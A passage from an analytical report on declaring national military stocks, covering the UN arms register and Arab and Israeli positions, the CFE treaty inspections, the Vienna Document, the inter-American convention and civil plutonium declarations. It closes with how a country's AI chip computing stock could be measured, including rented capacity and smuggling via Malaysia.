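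But the argument covers only wars with Israel. The UN created the register after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and Israel's weapons had no bearing on whether Kuwait should have worried about Iraq's. Arab governments that fear each other, or Iran, could still learn something from figures on conventional weapons.

### What Israel reports

Israel has reported since the register began. *Arms Watch*, SIPRI's study of the first reports (Laurance, Wezeman and Wulf, 1993), found that only three Middle Eastern states supplied transfer data for 1992. Israel and Egypt reported both imports and exports, and Libya, which was under a UN embargo, sent a nil return. According to Chalmers and Greene, Oman sent a note explaining why it gave no information, and Qatar and Tunisia sent some background information but no transfer data.

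The latest Israeli report that Wezeman and colleagues mention covers exports in 2018. The register's online database would show whether Israel has reported for later years. Israel's reports to the UN are more informative than its national ones, which give only the total value of its arms exports, without a breakdown by recipient. The United States, by contrast, provides more information in its national reports than in its reports to the UN.

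Israel, however, has behaved much like China, Russia and India on stocks. The UN's tables for 2005 and 2017 do not list it among the states that reported holdings.

Israel's general position on arms control in the Middle East is that peace and normal relations must come before agreements on the most sensitive weapons. Applied to the register, this would mean reporting transfers now and disclosing more once the region is safer. That matches Israel's practice, but applying the position to the register is an inference, because Israel did not explain its 2025 vote on the register.

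The "peace first" argument would be more convincing if states that had made peace had become more open. Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979 and Jordan did so in 1994, yet none of the three reported holdings for 2005 or 2017. Israel could reply that two treaties have not made the region peaceful, and that Iran could also read any figure Israel published to reassure Egypt. India has a similar problem with Pakistan and China.

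A nuclear entry would be even harder for Israel to accept. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and it would come under pressure to do one or the other if the form had a nuclear column. Reporting is voluntary, so Israel could leave the column blank, but other governments would draw their own conclusions from that.

Israel's votes in 2025 were consistent with this position. It voted against two drafts on nuclear weapons in the Middle East, both submitted by Egypt, one of them on behalf of the Arab League. Four days later it voted for the resolution that supports the register. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records all three votes by country.

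### The vote of 2025

The First Committee approved the register resolution on 4 November 2025 by 149 votes to none, with 25 abstentions. Nineteen of the abstainers belong to the Arab League, including Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The other six were Cuba, Equatorial Guinea, Iran, Kenya, Nicaragua and Uganda. Comoros was the only League member to vote in favour. Syria did not vote, and Palestine cannot vote because it is an observer.

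The full General Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/28 in December by 150 votes to none, again with 25 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by a disarmament group. The same countries probably abstained both times, since the committee and Assembly totals differ by only one vote in favour, but the committee's list of names does not prove it.

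Morocco's statement for the Arab Group is the only explanation any abstainer gave. Reaching Critical Will lists two other governments that explained their votes, the United States and Liberia, and both voted in favour. In separate statements that session, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates aligned themselves with the Arab Group in general terms. The six abstainers from outside the Arab League gave no reasons, so we can't assume they supported the Arab position.

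Arab governments were once more supportive of the register. When the UN General Assembly created it in 1991, 150 states, including Algeria and Bahrain, voted in favour and only two abstained. By the 2000 vote, Algeria and Bahrain were abstaining, along with 14 other states. Between the two votes, three expert groups met and left the reporting of holdings optional. The timing supports the Arab Group's account that its members backed the register because they expected it to expand, and lost patience when it did not.

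### Saudi Arabia and the Emirates

As of 2020 neither Saudi Arabia nor the United Arab Emirates had ever reported to the register. Both were among the world's 20 largest arms importers in 1992, and 14 of those 20 reported for that year.

At first, their purchases became public anyway because suppliers reported them. The exporters that reported for 1992 accounted for 98 percent of the value of major arms exports, by SIPRI's count, and Laurance and colleagues were able to compile a Saudi import report entirely from suppliers' declarations. The exercise revealed French artillery sales to Saudi Arabia that had not been public. Chalmers and Greene called this "enforced transparency" and said it must irritate the governments concerned.

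By 2020 supplier reports were giving a less complete picture. Wezeman and colleagues found that reports from the main suppliers, the United States and Western European countries, included only part of the major arms that the two states had acquired. This is partly because some arms fit none of the register's categories. Among these were the advanced air and missile defence systems that both countries had bought from the United States, which greatly strengthened them against Iran. Those purchases are known from American national documents instead. Local assembly also keeps some arms out of supplier reports, as with the six Emirati corvettes.

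Suppliers also omit some deliveries to other Arab importers from their reports. China did not report six combat aircraft it delivered to Sudan in 2017–18, and Sudan, like Algeria, had never submitted a report.

Iran, the main rival of both Gulf states, is hardly more open.

| As of 2020 | UN arms register | UN military spending reports | Published at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Never reported | Never reported | Total military spending |
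| United Arab Emirates | Never reported | Never reported | No comprehensive spending data |
| Iran | Last report covered 1998 | Never reported | Spending in broad categories |

None of the three publishes an overview of the weapons it holds or buys. The register's database would show whether any of them has begun reporting since 2020.

### Principle or convenience?

The Arab governments may sincerely object to revealing their forces while Israel conceals its most important weapons, or they may prefer secrecy anyway and Israel's arsenal gives them a respectable reason for it.

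The UN's system for reporting military spending is a good test of whether the Arab states' objections explain their refusal to use the register, because it has neither of the faults they find there. It counts spending on weapons whether a state buys them abroad or from its own factories, and the detailed form has a line for nuclear warheads and bombs. If unequal treatment were the obstacle, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates should have been more willing to use this system. By 2020 neither ever had, although Saudi Arabia could have submitted the total it already publishes. In 2025 the committee adopted the resolution on the system without a vote, so the Arab Group did not object to it there. Israel could still leave the nuclear line empty, but the evidence counts against the view that these two states stay out of the register on principle.

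Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not report for 1992, when the register was new and its founders still expected to add holdings. Disappointment at the failure of later expert groups cannot explain why they did not report that year. They might already have objected to the register's narrow initial scope, as other importers did, but Egypt reported that year under the same rules.

Israel is also an odd explanation for Gulf secrecy, since the Gulf states' main rival is Iran. A full Israeli declaration, warheads included, would not change what Iran could learn from a list of Saudi aircraft. The Emirates, Bahrain and Morocco agreed to establish relations with Israel in 2020 but still abstained in 2025, and Morocco read out the group's statement. They may have been following the group's position more than their own judgement. Algeria's main tensions are with Morocco. According to a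 United Nations transcript, its delegate made a different argument in October 2025, stressing the sovereign right of states to acquire conventional weapons, though the register does not limit that right.

Egypt's refusal looks more like a matter of principle. It reported its transfers for 1992, so it was willing to take part at least once. It also sponsors the yearly resolution on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, where its own secrets are not at stake. And if the UN granted the Arab League's demand, Arab states would have to disclose their own weapons holdings or refuse publicly, whereas a government looking only for an excuse might have asked for something that exposed only Israel.

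However, the demand to include nuclear weapons was always unlikely to succeed, because nuclear powers could block it. Arab governments could therefore call for full disclosure with little risk of having to provide it. They have repeated the same position for a quarter of a century, which is evidence of convenience as much as of sincerity.

Evidence that these states publish their holdings at home would help to separate the readings. If Saudi Arabia published a list of its tanks and aircraft but refused to send it to the UN, its objection would clearly be to the register. Its silence at home is harder to interpret, because Israel and Iran can read Saudi documents, and a government that sincerely objected to unequal exposure would have the same reason to publish nothing anywhere.

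Kuwait reported its holdings for 2005, the same year Egypt told the committee on the Arab League's behalf that the register did not meet the region's needs. Kuwait had more reason than most to want warning of a neighbour's build-up, and the League's common position did not stop it from reporting. Arab governments that did not report could have done the same.

Libya predicted in 2001 that a broader register would attract more permanent participants, but it did not name any. Egypt or Saudi Arabia could most clearly show that its objection is one of principle by promising to declare its holdings in any year in which Israel does too. It would not have to disclose anything unless Israel accepted, and refusing to make the offer would be hard to reconcile with a complaint about unequal exposure. Either state could also report now and ask the UN not to publish the figures. The next chance to make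 such an offer in writing will come when the register's expert group meets in 2027 and 2028.

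## Agreements under which states do declare stocks

Russia has never reported its holdings to the UN register. But from 1992 to 2007 it gave the other parties to a European treaty a yearly list of its tanks, guns and combat aircraft west of the Urals, and let foreign officers visit its bases to count them. It still publishes how much civil plutonium it has. China did the same for about two decades before it stopped. Governments that withhold stock data from the UN have therefore supplied some under other terms. Both the terms and the results differed considerably between Europe, the Americas and the nuclear industry.

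### The European treaty: counting weapons against a ceiling

In November 1990, the 22 members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It limited the heavy weapons each bloc could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. The treaty's preamble lists eliminating the capability for surprise attack as a high priority.

| Weapon | Limit for each bloc | Limit for both |
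|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 13,600 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 4,000 |

A summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, gives the same limits for each bloc except on armoured vehicles. It lists 36,000 of these per bloc, which is inconsistent with the treaty's total of 60,000 for both blocs.

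These are the first five of the register's seven categories, with slightly different definitions. The other two are warships and missiles. This was probably the most thoroughly inspected exchange of conventional stocks ever attempted, but it left out missiles, the category that even Japan and Canada withhold from the UN, so no party had to reveal how long its missiles would last in a war.

Each party had to declare its holdings to show that it was keeping within the ceilings. Every December it sent the other parties its figures for the coming 1 January, broken down to individual brigades and regiments, with each unit's location and weapons by type.

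That detail also made inspection possible. An officer who visits one base can compare the tanks there with the number declared for that unit, but the visit would barely help check a national total. NTI describes three inspection quotas. The first set how many inspections a state had to accept at its declared sites, and the second set how many it could carry out in other countries. The third covered challenge inspections, which could take place anywhere on a state's territory, so a government that left a depot off its list could still be caught hiding tanks there.

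Inspectors saw only a sample of sites each year, but a sample can be enough. Suppose an army declares 200 sites and inspectors visit 30 of them at random, or 15 percent, which is about what the treaty allowed each year once the reductions were over. If the army keeps extra tanks at one site, the chance that inspectors go there that year is 15 percent. If it keeps them at ten sites, the chance that inspectors reach at least one is:

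*1 − (170 × 169 × … × 161) ÷ (200 × 199 × … × 191) ≈ 0.81*

A small violation would probably go undetected for years, but one large enough to matter militarily would need many sites and would probably be detected. A SIPRI study of the treaty also calculated how the probability of detecting a violation depends on the number of inspections. My example has a weakness, because a careful cheat would lower the odds of detection by moving the extra tanks when inspectors announced a visit.

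By November 1995, when the reduction period ended, the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons. Over the treaty's life they carried out more than 4,000 on-site inspections. Both numbers are far higher than under any other agreement on conventional arms.

The declarations still caused disputes. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, which legally removed them from the count without destroying them. Two decades later, the United States suspected Armenia of failing to report equipment it had received from Russia. Without a declared stock and a right to inspect it, other governments would have had little basis for such a complaint.

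### Russia's suspension and withdrawal

In December 2007, Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and stopped sending data and accepting inspections. It objected to NATO's enlargement and to limits on where it could station forces within its own territory. It also wanted NATO members to ratify the 1999 revision of the treaty, which they refused to do until Russian troops left Georgia and Moldova.

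NATO members kept sending Russia their own figures for almost four years, until November 2011. Russia completed its withdrawal from the treaty on 7 November 2023, during its full-scale war against Ukraine. The same day, the NATO members that belonged to the treaty announced that they would suspend it.

Russia's complaints in 2007 were mostly about the limits, not disclosure. Consistent with this, Russia continued for years to exchange some military data under the Vienna Document, which sets no limits on forces. But the Vienna Document requires less detail and allows fewer inspections, so Russia may also have preferred it for those reasons.

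### The Vienna Document: an exchange without limits

The Vienna Document is a set of confidence-building measures agreed by the members of the OSCE, including the United States, Canada, Russia and the Central Asian republics. Wezeman and colleagues note that it requires each state to report part of its military holdings and its procurement of major arms to the others every year. This is a political commitment, not a treaty obligation. Each state must accept up to three inspections a year and short visits to check its reports on particular units.

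OSCE states share their reports on holdings only with one another. They also exchange reports on their arms transfers, in the register's format, and the OSCE has published those on its website since 2017. This difference is roughly what one would expect if data on stocks are more sensitive than data on transfers.

The exchange did not prevent war. In February 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain its troop build-up near the border, and Russia gave no satisfactory answer. Russia appears to have stopped supplying its yearly data in 2023. Outsiders cannot easily judge the state of the exchange in 2025 and 2026 because the participants keep the reports confidential. Whether Russia still reports would matter more than how many states do, since most of the others are allies or friendly neighbours.

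### The Americas: a legal duty that states stopped meeting

The Inter-American Convention on Transparency in Conventional Weapons Acquisitions makes binding some of the reporting that the register only invites. Members of the Organization of American States (OAS) adopted it in June 1999, and it entered into force in November 2002. Its parties must notify one another when they acquire major weapons, whether imported or built at home, and must report their imports and exports every year. The convention uses the register's seven categories. The Secretary-General called it a "landmark" in the United Nations report of 2000.

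The convention does not require parties to declare their holdings, but full reporting would have shown a build-up as it happened, including one supplied entirely by local factories.

By 2020 only 17 of the 35 members of the Organization of American States had joined the convention. The United States, which has by far the largest military budget of the members, signed it but never ratified it. Wezeman and colleagues found no public record of any party reporting an acquisition since 2015, although work connected with the convention was still going on in 2018.

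Governments seem to have stopped complying without anyone making them resume. They may instead have sent notices that the OAS did not publish. They may also have had little to report in some years, but it is unlikely that 17 countries acquired no major weapons between 2015 and 2020.

The convention put imports and national production under the same duty, yet its parties still stopped reporting acquisitions. This weakens the argument that importers avoid the register because it treats them unfairly. More than a dozen states in Latin America and the Caribbean were still reporting to the register in 2023 and 2024, with no legal duty to do so. A legal duty alone was therefore not enough to keep states reporting, but the comparison does not show that a voluntary system works better, because some of the register reports were probably copies of reports that the Arms Trade Treaty required.

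The difference could have several causes. The convention has no inspectors, and it sets no ceiling that would give a neighbour a reason to check the figures. The region's strongest military power did not join. Relations between most of the parties were fairly calm, so a missing notice was unlikely to alarm anyone. All of these were true at once, and the record does not show which mattered most.

### Civil plutonium: nine governments and one form

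Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a country that chemically separates it from the spent fuel can use it in weapons. Even plutonium from ordinary power reactors would work in a simple bomb, according to Friess, Kütt and colleagues in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*. A large civil stock therefore gives a country's neighbours some reason to worry, whatever the country plans to do with it.

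In late 1997, Belgium, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States adopted common guidelines on managing plutonium without signing a treaty. Each sent a note to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material around the world. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1998) reproduces the notes, in which the governments present the guidelines as national policies they have "decided to adopt".

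Under the guidelines, each government publishes its holdings of separated civil plutonium as of 31 December. The form has four lines, for plutonium in stores at reprocessing plants, in manufacture, in finished fuel, and elsewhere. Separate notes cover plutonium that is foreign-owned, held abroad or in transit. A second form gives estimates of the plutonium still in spent fuel, but China committed only to the first form.

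Each figure appears beside the previous year's, so a later report can partly fill a gap. The United States sent no report for 2023, but its report for 2024 included some figures for 2023.

### What the figures show

The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts, collects the declared figures for the end of 2024 in *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026).

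| State | In the country (tonnes) | Owned (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 140.9 | 116.8 |
| France | 113.7 | 99.25 |
| Russia | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| United States | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| Japan | 8.6 | 44.4 |
| Belgium | under 0.05 | – |
| Switzerland | under 0.002 | – |
| Germany | 0 | Not reported |
| China | No report | No report |

Japan owns 44.4 tonnes of plutonium, but 35.8 tonnes of it, about four-fifths, is in Britain and France. Counting plutonium by location gives a total of about 379 tonnes. Adding everything Japan owns to the British and French figures by location would count the 35.8 tonnes twice and raise the total to about 414 tonnes. Computing power that one country owns and another hosts raises the same question of whose stock it is.

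When a state stores plutonium abroad, readers can also roughly check its declaration against the host country's, which they can't do for stocks kept at home. Japan says it has 21.7 tonnes in the United Kingdom and 14.1 tonnes in France. The United Kingdom reports holding 24.1 tonnes of foreign plutonium and France 14.45 tonnes, so both totals are large enough to include Japan's stocks. If Japan had claimed 20 tonnes in France, its figure would have exceeded the French total.

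States round the figures on the form to the nearest 100 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so rounding alone could hide enough for about six, and detecting a small theft or diversion requires inspectors. The declarations are useful for following national policy and the growth of large stocks, such as France's, which rose from 91.9 tonnes at the end of 2022 to 99.25 tonnes two years later.

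By the panel's count, about 146 of the 379 tonnes of declared material are under safeguards, the system of accounts and inspections run by the IAEA or by Euratom, its European Union counterpart. This includes Japan's plutonium and France's own. Russia does not open its declared civil plutonium to the IAEA, according to Friess and colleagues, so other governments largely have to trust its figure of 66.1 tonnes.

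### Keeping military material out

The guidelines apply to plutonium in peaceful use, and to military plutonium only after a government decides it no longer needs the material for defence. They leave out the stocks that rivals care about most. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that 140 of the world's 570 tonnes of separated plutonium are in weapons or available for them, including about 88 tonnes in Russia and 38 in the United States.

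Governments differ on when they declare surplus military plutonium. Most of the 49.4 tonnes of plutonium that the United States declares is surplus military material, and much of it is believed to still be in weapon components. China and Russia said in 1997 that they would report surplus military plutonium only after transferring it to peaceful use. Russia therefore omits from its declaration 25 tonnes that it pledged not to use in weapons but has not transferred.

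A government can also return civil material to military use. Russia formally withdrew from the agreement behind that pledge in October 2025. France has said it will use plutonium from dismantled weapons to make new ones if necessary. A declaration of civil stock shows what a government currently assigns to peaceful use, which is less reassuring to other countries than a promise to keep it there that inspectors can check.

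Leaving out military stocks probably made the guidelines acceptable to the five nuclear powers that adopted them, but two of those powers have published figures that cover military material. The United Kingdom declared 21.9 tonnes of military highly enriched uranium, the other main bomb material, as of March 2002. The United States declared a government plutonium inventory of 95.4 tonnes as of September 2009. These were occasional national disclosures that neither government undertook to repeat every year.

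### How reliably the nine have reported

Eight of the nine governments reported for 2024, a much higher rate than the register's, but three of the eight had almost nothing to declare. Germany reported no separated plutonium in the country for the fifth year running, and Belgium described part of its holdings as "not zero, but less than 50 kg".

The larger holders have declared less regularly. The United States skipped 2023 and also has no entry for the end of 2019 in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States*, the agency's running list of declarations. The United Kingdom's regulator published the British figures for 2023 in October 2024, but the IAEA did not circulate them until June 2025. The delay looks administrative, since the figures were already public.

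Russia sent its report for 2024 in July 2025, more than three years into the full-scale war in Ukraine and long after it left the European treaty. Japan has published its plutonium figures every year since 1994, before the guidelines existed. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) published the 2025 figures in August 2026. According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, Japan's total did not change in 2025 because it recovered no more plutonium from reprocessing abroad and loaded no new plutonium fuel.

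A state can report without fail while its reports become less informative, as even Japan's have in one respect. Matsukubo notes in *Japan’s Separated Plutonium Inventory (as of Dec. 31, 2024)* that the government used to list each facility's holdings separately, but since the end of 2022 it has combined those of its two main nuclear operators.

India has about 10 tonnes of plutonium from power reactors but never joined the system and makes no declaration. A related pledge on civil highly enriched uranium has led to far less reporting than the plutonium guidelines. More than 20 states promised in 2017 to reduce their stocks and report on them regularly, but by early 2025 only Norway and Australia had reported, and each had less than 4 kilograms.

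### Why China may have stopped

China's last declaration was for the end of 2016, when it had 40.9 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017) shows that China sent the declaration in September 2017, with a note citing its commitment under the guidelines. By March 2026 China had missed eight reports in a row, and the panel's June 2026 overview mentions no new one.

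China had been late before; for example, it reported its stocks for 2008 and 2009 together in December 2010. But a gap of eight reports is too long to attribute to slow paperwork, especially as China has continued to report arms transfers and military spending to the UN.

The timing suggests a strategic reason. China's declared 40.9 kilograms was just over 1 percent of its estimated military stock of about 3 tonnes, so publishing it revealed very little. China has since been expanding its capacity to separate plutonium and building fast reactors, which can produce more of it. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, calculates that these civil plants could in theory supply plutonium for about 100 warheads a year in the 2020s and 200 a year from the 2030s, if China disregarded the political risks. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts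 China's arsenal at about 600 warheads.

At that scale, a yearly civil figure would help other countries estimate how fast China could enlarge its arsenal. If inspectors could confirm the figure, it would also help China show that it was not diverting the material. China has not explained its silence in any statement found so far, so the link between its silence and its arsenal is an inference. Technical delays at the new plants, or a decision that nobody reviewed after 2017, could also explain the missing figures.

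Other governments have pressed for the reports to resume. In May 2023 the G7 countries called on every state that had promised to declare its civil plutonium to do so, according to a United Nations document, though the passage does not name China. *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, repeats the 2025 white paper's case for voluntary transparency. It lists types of civil facility that China has opened to IAEA safeguards, 30 facilities in all, but does not mention reprocessing plants.

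### Which features kept states reporting?

| | European treaty | Vienna Document | Inter-American convention | Plutonium guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Data | Military holdings by unit | Some military holdings and procurement | New weapons, imports and exports | Civil stocks |
| Who sees them | Other parties | Other participants | Other parties, with some public records | Everyone |
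| Checks | Regular and challenge inspections | A few inspections and visits | None | Safeguards on about 39 percent |
| If one state stops | Others stopped sending it data after four years | Unclear | No visible response | Others continued |
| Record | Russia stopped in 2007 and left in 2023 | Russia appears to have stopped in 2023 | No public acquisition report after 2015 | Eight of nine reported for 2024 |

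There are too few cases, with too many differences between them, to measure how much each feature contributes to reporting. The comparison can still rule out some simple explanations, because a single counterexample can show that a feature does not guarantee reporting or that states can report without it.

The clearest result is that a legal duty to report is neither necessary nor sufficient. Parties to the inter-American convention stopped reporting acquisitions even though it required them to, while most governments still comply with the plutonium guidelines, which impose no legal duty. A legal duty may still help on average, as the Arms Trade Treaty's higher response rate suggests.

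States can also keep reporting without verification. Russia has sent its plutonium figures every year without opening the material to inspectors. But an unchecked figure reassures a rival much less, so the number of years a state has reported is a poor measure of how much trust its reports create. Declarations under the European treaty were well checked, but they ended when Russia no longer accepted the treaty's limits.

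Reciprocity seems to matter more for military stocks than for civil ones. NATO members eventually cut Russia off from their treaty data, whereas the other eight governments kept publishing their plutonium figures after China stopped. This could be because civil figures are less sensitive. It could also be because the plutonium figures are public, so a government could not withhold its own from China without withholding them from everyone else, including its own citizens.

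The effect of confidentiality is harder to assess. The European exchanges were confidential and the plutonium figures are public, and both lasted for many years, but they cover such different material that comparing them does little to isolate that effect. A better test would be a case in which a state refused to publish a figure and then agreed to share it in confidence.

The case for separating civil from military stocks is the one best supported by a single country's behaviour. Russia dropped out of an exchange of military holdings but continued to declare its civil plutonium, so a general dislike of disclosure cannot explain both decisions. However, the two systems also differ in other ways, since the plutonium guidelines set no limits, do not require Russia to admit foreign officers to its bases and would not help Ukraine count Russian tanks. Even with civil and military stocks separated,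 China stopped reporting once its civil programme had more military potential, and most of the states that made the 2017 uranium pledge did not report at all.

The states in each system also chose to join it, mostly in the 1990s, when relations between the major powers were unusually good. Some of the apparent effect of a system's design may instead come from that period, or from the kind of government willing to join. Russia has continued to declare its civil plutonium through the worst relations with the West since the Cold War, which is the best evidence against a purely political explanation.

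## What chip transfer records reveal and miss about a country's AI computing

The governments that publish their civil plutonium holdings agreed beforehand to count separated plutonium by weight as of 31 December. No such agreement exists for AI computing power. A government that wanted to declare its own would have to choose a unit of measurement, because one AI chip can be several times as powerful as another, and decide which chips to count as the country's.

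### Why the number and type of chips matter

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Developers use large numbers of these chips to do research, train models and run the finished models, according to *AI Chip Users*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that produces many of the public estimates in this field.

The number of chips determines how long a job takes. Roughly:

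*days = total calculations ÷ (number of chips × calculations per chip per day × share of that speed achieved)*

If 100,000 chips can train a model in 90 days, 10,000 of the same chips would need 900 days, and 100,000 chips half as fast would need 180 days. In practice, large fleets lose some speed because the chips wait for data from one another. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, so a stock large enough for a leading model one year may be too small the next.

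A chip's type affects which jobs it does well. Each chip has logic that does the arithmetic and memory that supplies the data, and fast logic is wasted if the memory is slow. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, gave one version of its Ascend 950 slower memory because fast memory is scarce in China. Epoch AI describes this version as suited to processing a user's prompt but less suited to writing the answer.

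Analysts usually convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), multiples of the rated speed of the H100, which the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI rates Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.76 H100e, its newer Ascend 950DT at about 0.5, and Nvidia's B300 at about 2.5. A million B300s therefore have more than three times the rated computing power of a million 910Cs. The unit leaves out memory and software, and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so it probably overstates how well Chinese chips perform in practice.

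### Located, owned or usable

A national compute stock can mean the computing power located in a country, the computing power its firms and government own, or the computing power they can use. Location is the easiest to define, and it shows which country's laws apply to the chips and whose electricity they use. But Malaysia has several very large data centres, and a count by location credits all of them to Malaysia, regardless of who owns or rents the machines.

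Counting by ownership assigns most of the world's stock to the United States. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including what they keep abroad. But ownership can be hard to establish. Megaspeed is reported to be South-East Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. Its owners may have ties to China, according to C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks. Those imports could count as Chinese, depending on who the owners are.

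The third meaning exists because companies rent so much computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most developers of the leading models don't own the chips they use. A company can also use chips abroad without buying or importing any. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models in data centres there and bring them home.

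None of the three totals shows how much computing power a government controls. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares countries by where firms have their headquarters and by where the work takes place. Companies based in Switzerland are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but work on Swiss territory accounts for only one. For Vietnam the figures are one and four. Liu and Turobov write that neither kind of link establishes government control on its own.

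### One country, three honest totals

Suppose a country starts the year with AI chips worth 500,000 H100e on its territory and exports none.

| | Thousand H100e |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 500 |
| Legal imports | + 120 |
| Chips made at home | + 80 |
| Smuggled chips | + 50 |
| Retirements | − 50 |
| **Closing stock in the country** | **700** |

This is the same accounting identity as for tanks, with a line added for smuggling. The legal trade record shows 120, while the country's stock grew by 200.

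Foreign companies own 150 of the 700 in the closing stock. The country's firms have another 100 in data centres abroad and also rent capacity from foreign companies.

| Thousand H100e | Located | Owned | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home, owned by its firms or government | 550 | 550 | 550 |
| At home, foreign-owned | 150 | – | 60 |
| Abroad, owned by its firms | – | 100 | 100 |
| Abroad, rented from foreign owners | – | – | 220 |
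| Own capacity rented out to foreigners | – | – | − 30 |
| **Total** | **700** | **650** | **900** |

The 60 in the last column is what local customers rent from foreign owners inside the country. All three totals are accurate, but the largest is 38 percent above the smallest. A government could truthfully declare 650 if it wanted to look harmless, or 900 if it wanted to attract investors.

Which total matters most depends on what a rival fears. In peacetime, 900 is the best guide to what the country can train and run. In a serious crisis, foreign governments could cut off the country's access to machines abroad, and the country could seize the foreign-owned machines on its soil. It would then have the 700 it started with.

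Each chip has one location and usually one owner, so national totals by location or by owner should add up to the world total. Totals of "usable" chips avoid double counting only if "usable" means capacity that customers have actually rented. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025 were commercially available to rent. If "usable" included everything a country's firms could rent, dozens of countries could declare the same 9 million.

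Two estimates, though they differ in date and method, together suggest that counting rented foreign computing would raise China's total by something like half. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smuggled chips provided 660,000 H100e, about a third of China's computing, which implies a total of very roughly 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign computing at about 1 million H100e in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

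### What licences, customs data and sales records supply

Three kinds of transfer record could fill in parts of the identity. Each misses different terms.

| Term | Export licences | Customs data | Chip makers' sales records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | Amount approved | Value, under broad codes | Number, type and first buyer |
| Chips made at home | Nothing | Nothing | Only the domestic maker's own |
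| Smuggled chips | Nothing | Sometimes a mismatch between countries | First destination only |
| Retirements | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Capacity owned abroad | Partly, if the licence names the owner | Nothing | Partly |
| Rented capacity | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Arms transfer records cannot show what a country held before the records began, but this gap matters much less for chips. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, the stock of four years ago was less than 1 percent of today's (1 ÷ 3.3⁴ ≈ 0.008). An analyst who adds up every chip sale since 2022 therefore counts almost the whole stock, whereas an army may still have tanks from the 1970s. Retirements also matter less, because chips old enough to scrap are a small part of the total.

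Licences show which transfers a government has allowed, but the chips may never be delivered. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to mainland China. Beijing had let some H200s in but had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has about the same rated speed as an H100, so the stored chips have nearly a third as much computing power as China had at the end of 2025. Whether they belong in China's stock depends on whether the count includes Hong Kong and chips in storage.

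Customs data have wider coverage, but their product codes predate the AI boom. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses the code for processors and controllers as a stand-in for AI chips. World imports under that code came to $304 billion in 2023, but it also covers processors for ordinary electronics. The paper uses a separate code for servers, which matters because many AI chips cross borders already mounted in them.

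Transfer records can also be wrong because shippers mislabel goods. In October 2026 Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million of AI servers that the shipper had declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Malaysia had begun requiring permits to ship American AI chips the year before. At about $40,000 per B300, the price Epoch AI gives, the shipment would amount to about 300 chips at most, so it is evidence that chips are shipped under false labels but little evidence of how many.

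Sales records identify chips precisely but don't show where they go after the first delivery. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that a server with banned Nvidia chips was found in Shanghai, and that its Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the server to Malaysia. Gigabyte's sales records would therefore still list the server in Malaysia.

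### How much has China smuggled?

Comparing two countries' customs records can reveal some of what each leaves out. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. She treats the gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Some of the gap could instead arise because importers often record where goods were made, while exporters record their next destination. Goods that pass through a third port then appear as trade between the two countries in only one country's records.

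If the smuggling explanation is right, someone declared these servers to Chinese customs. The trade breaks American law, but a Chinese importer may have no reason to hide it from China's government. That government could then know much more about its smuggled chips than the US government does, and could include them in a declaration if it were willing to admit having them.

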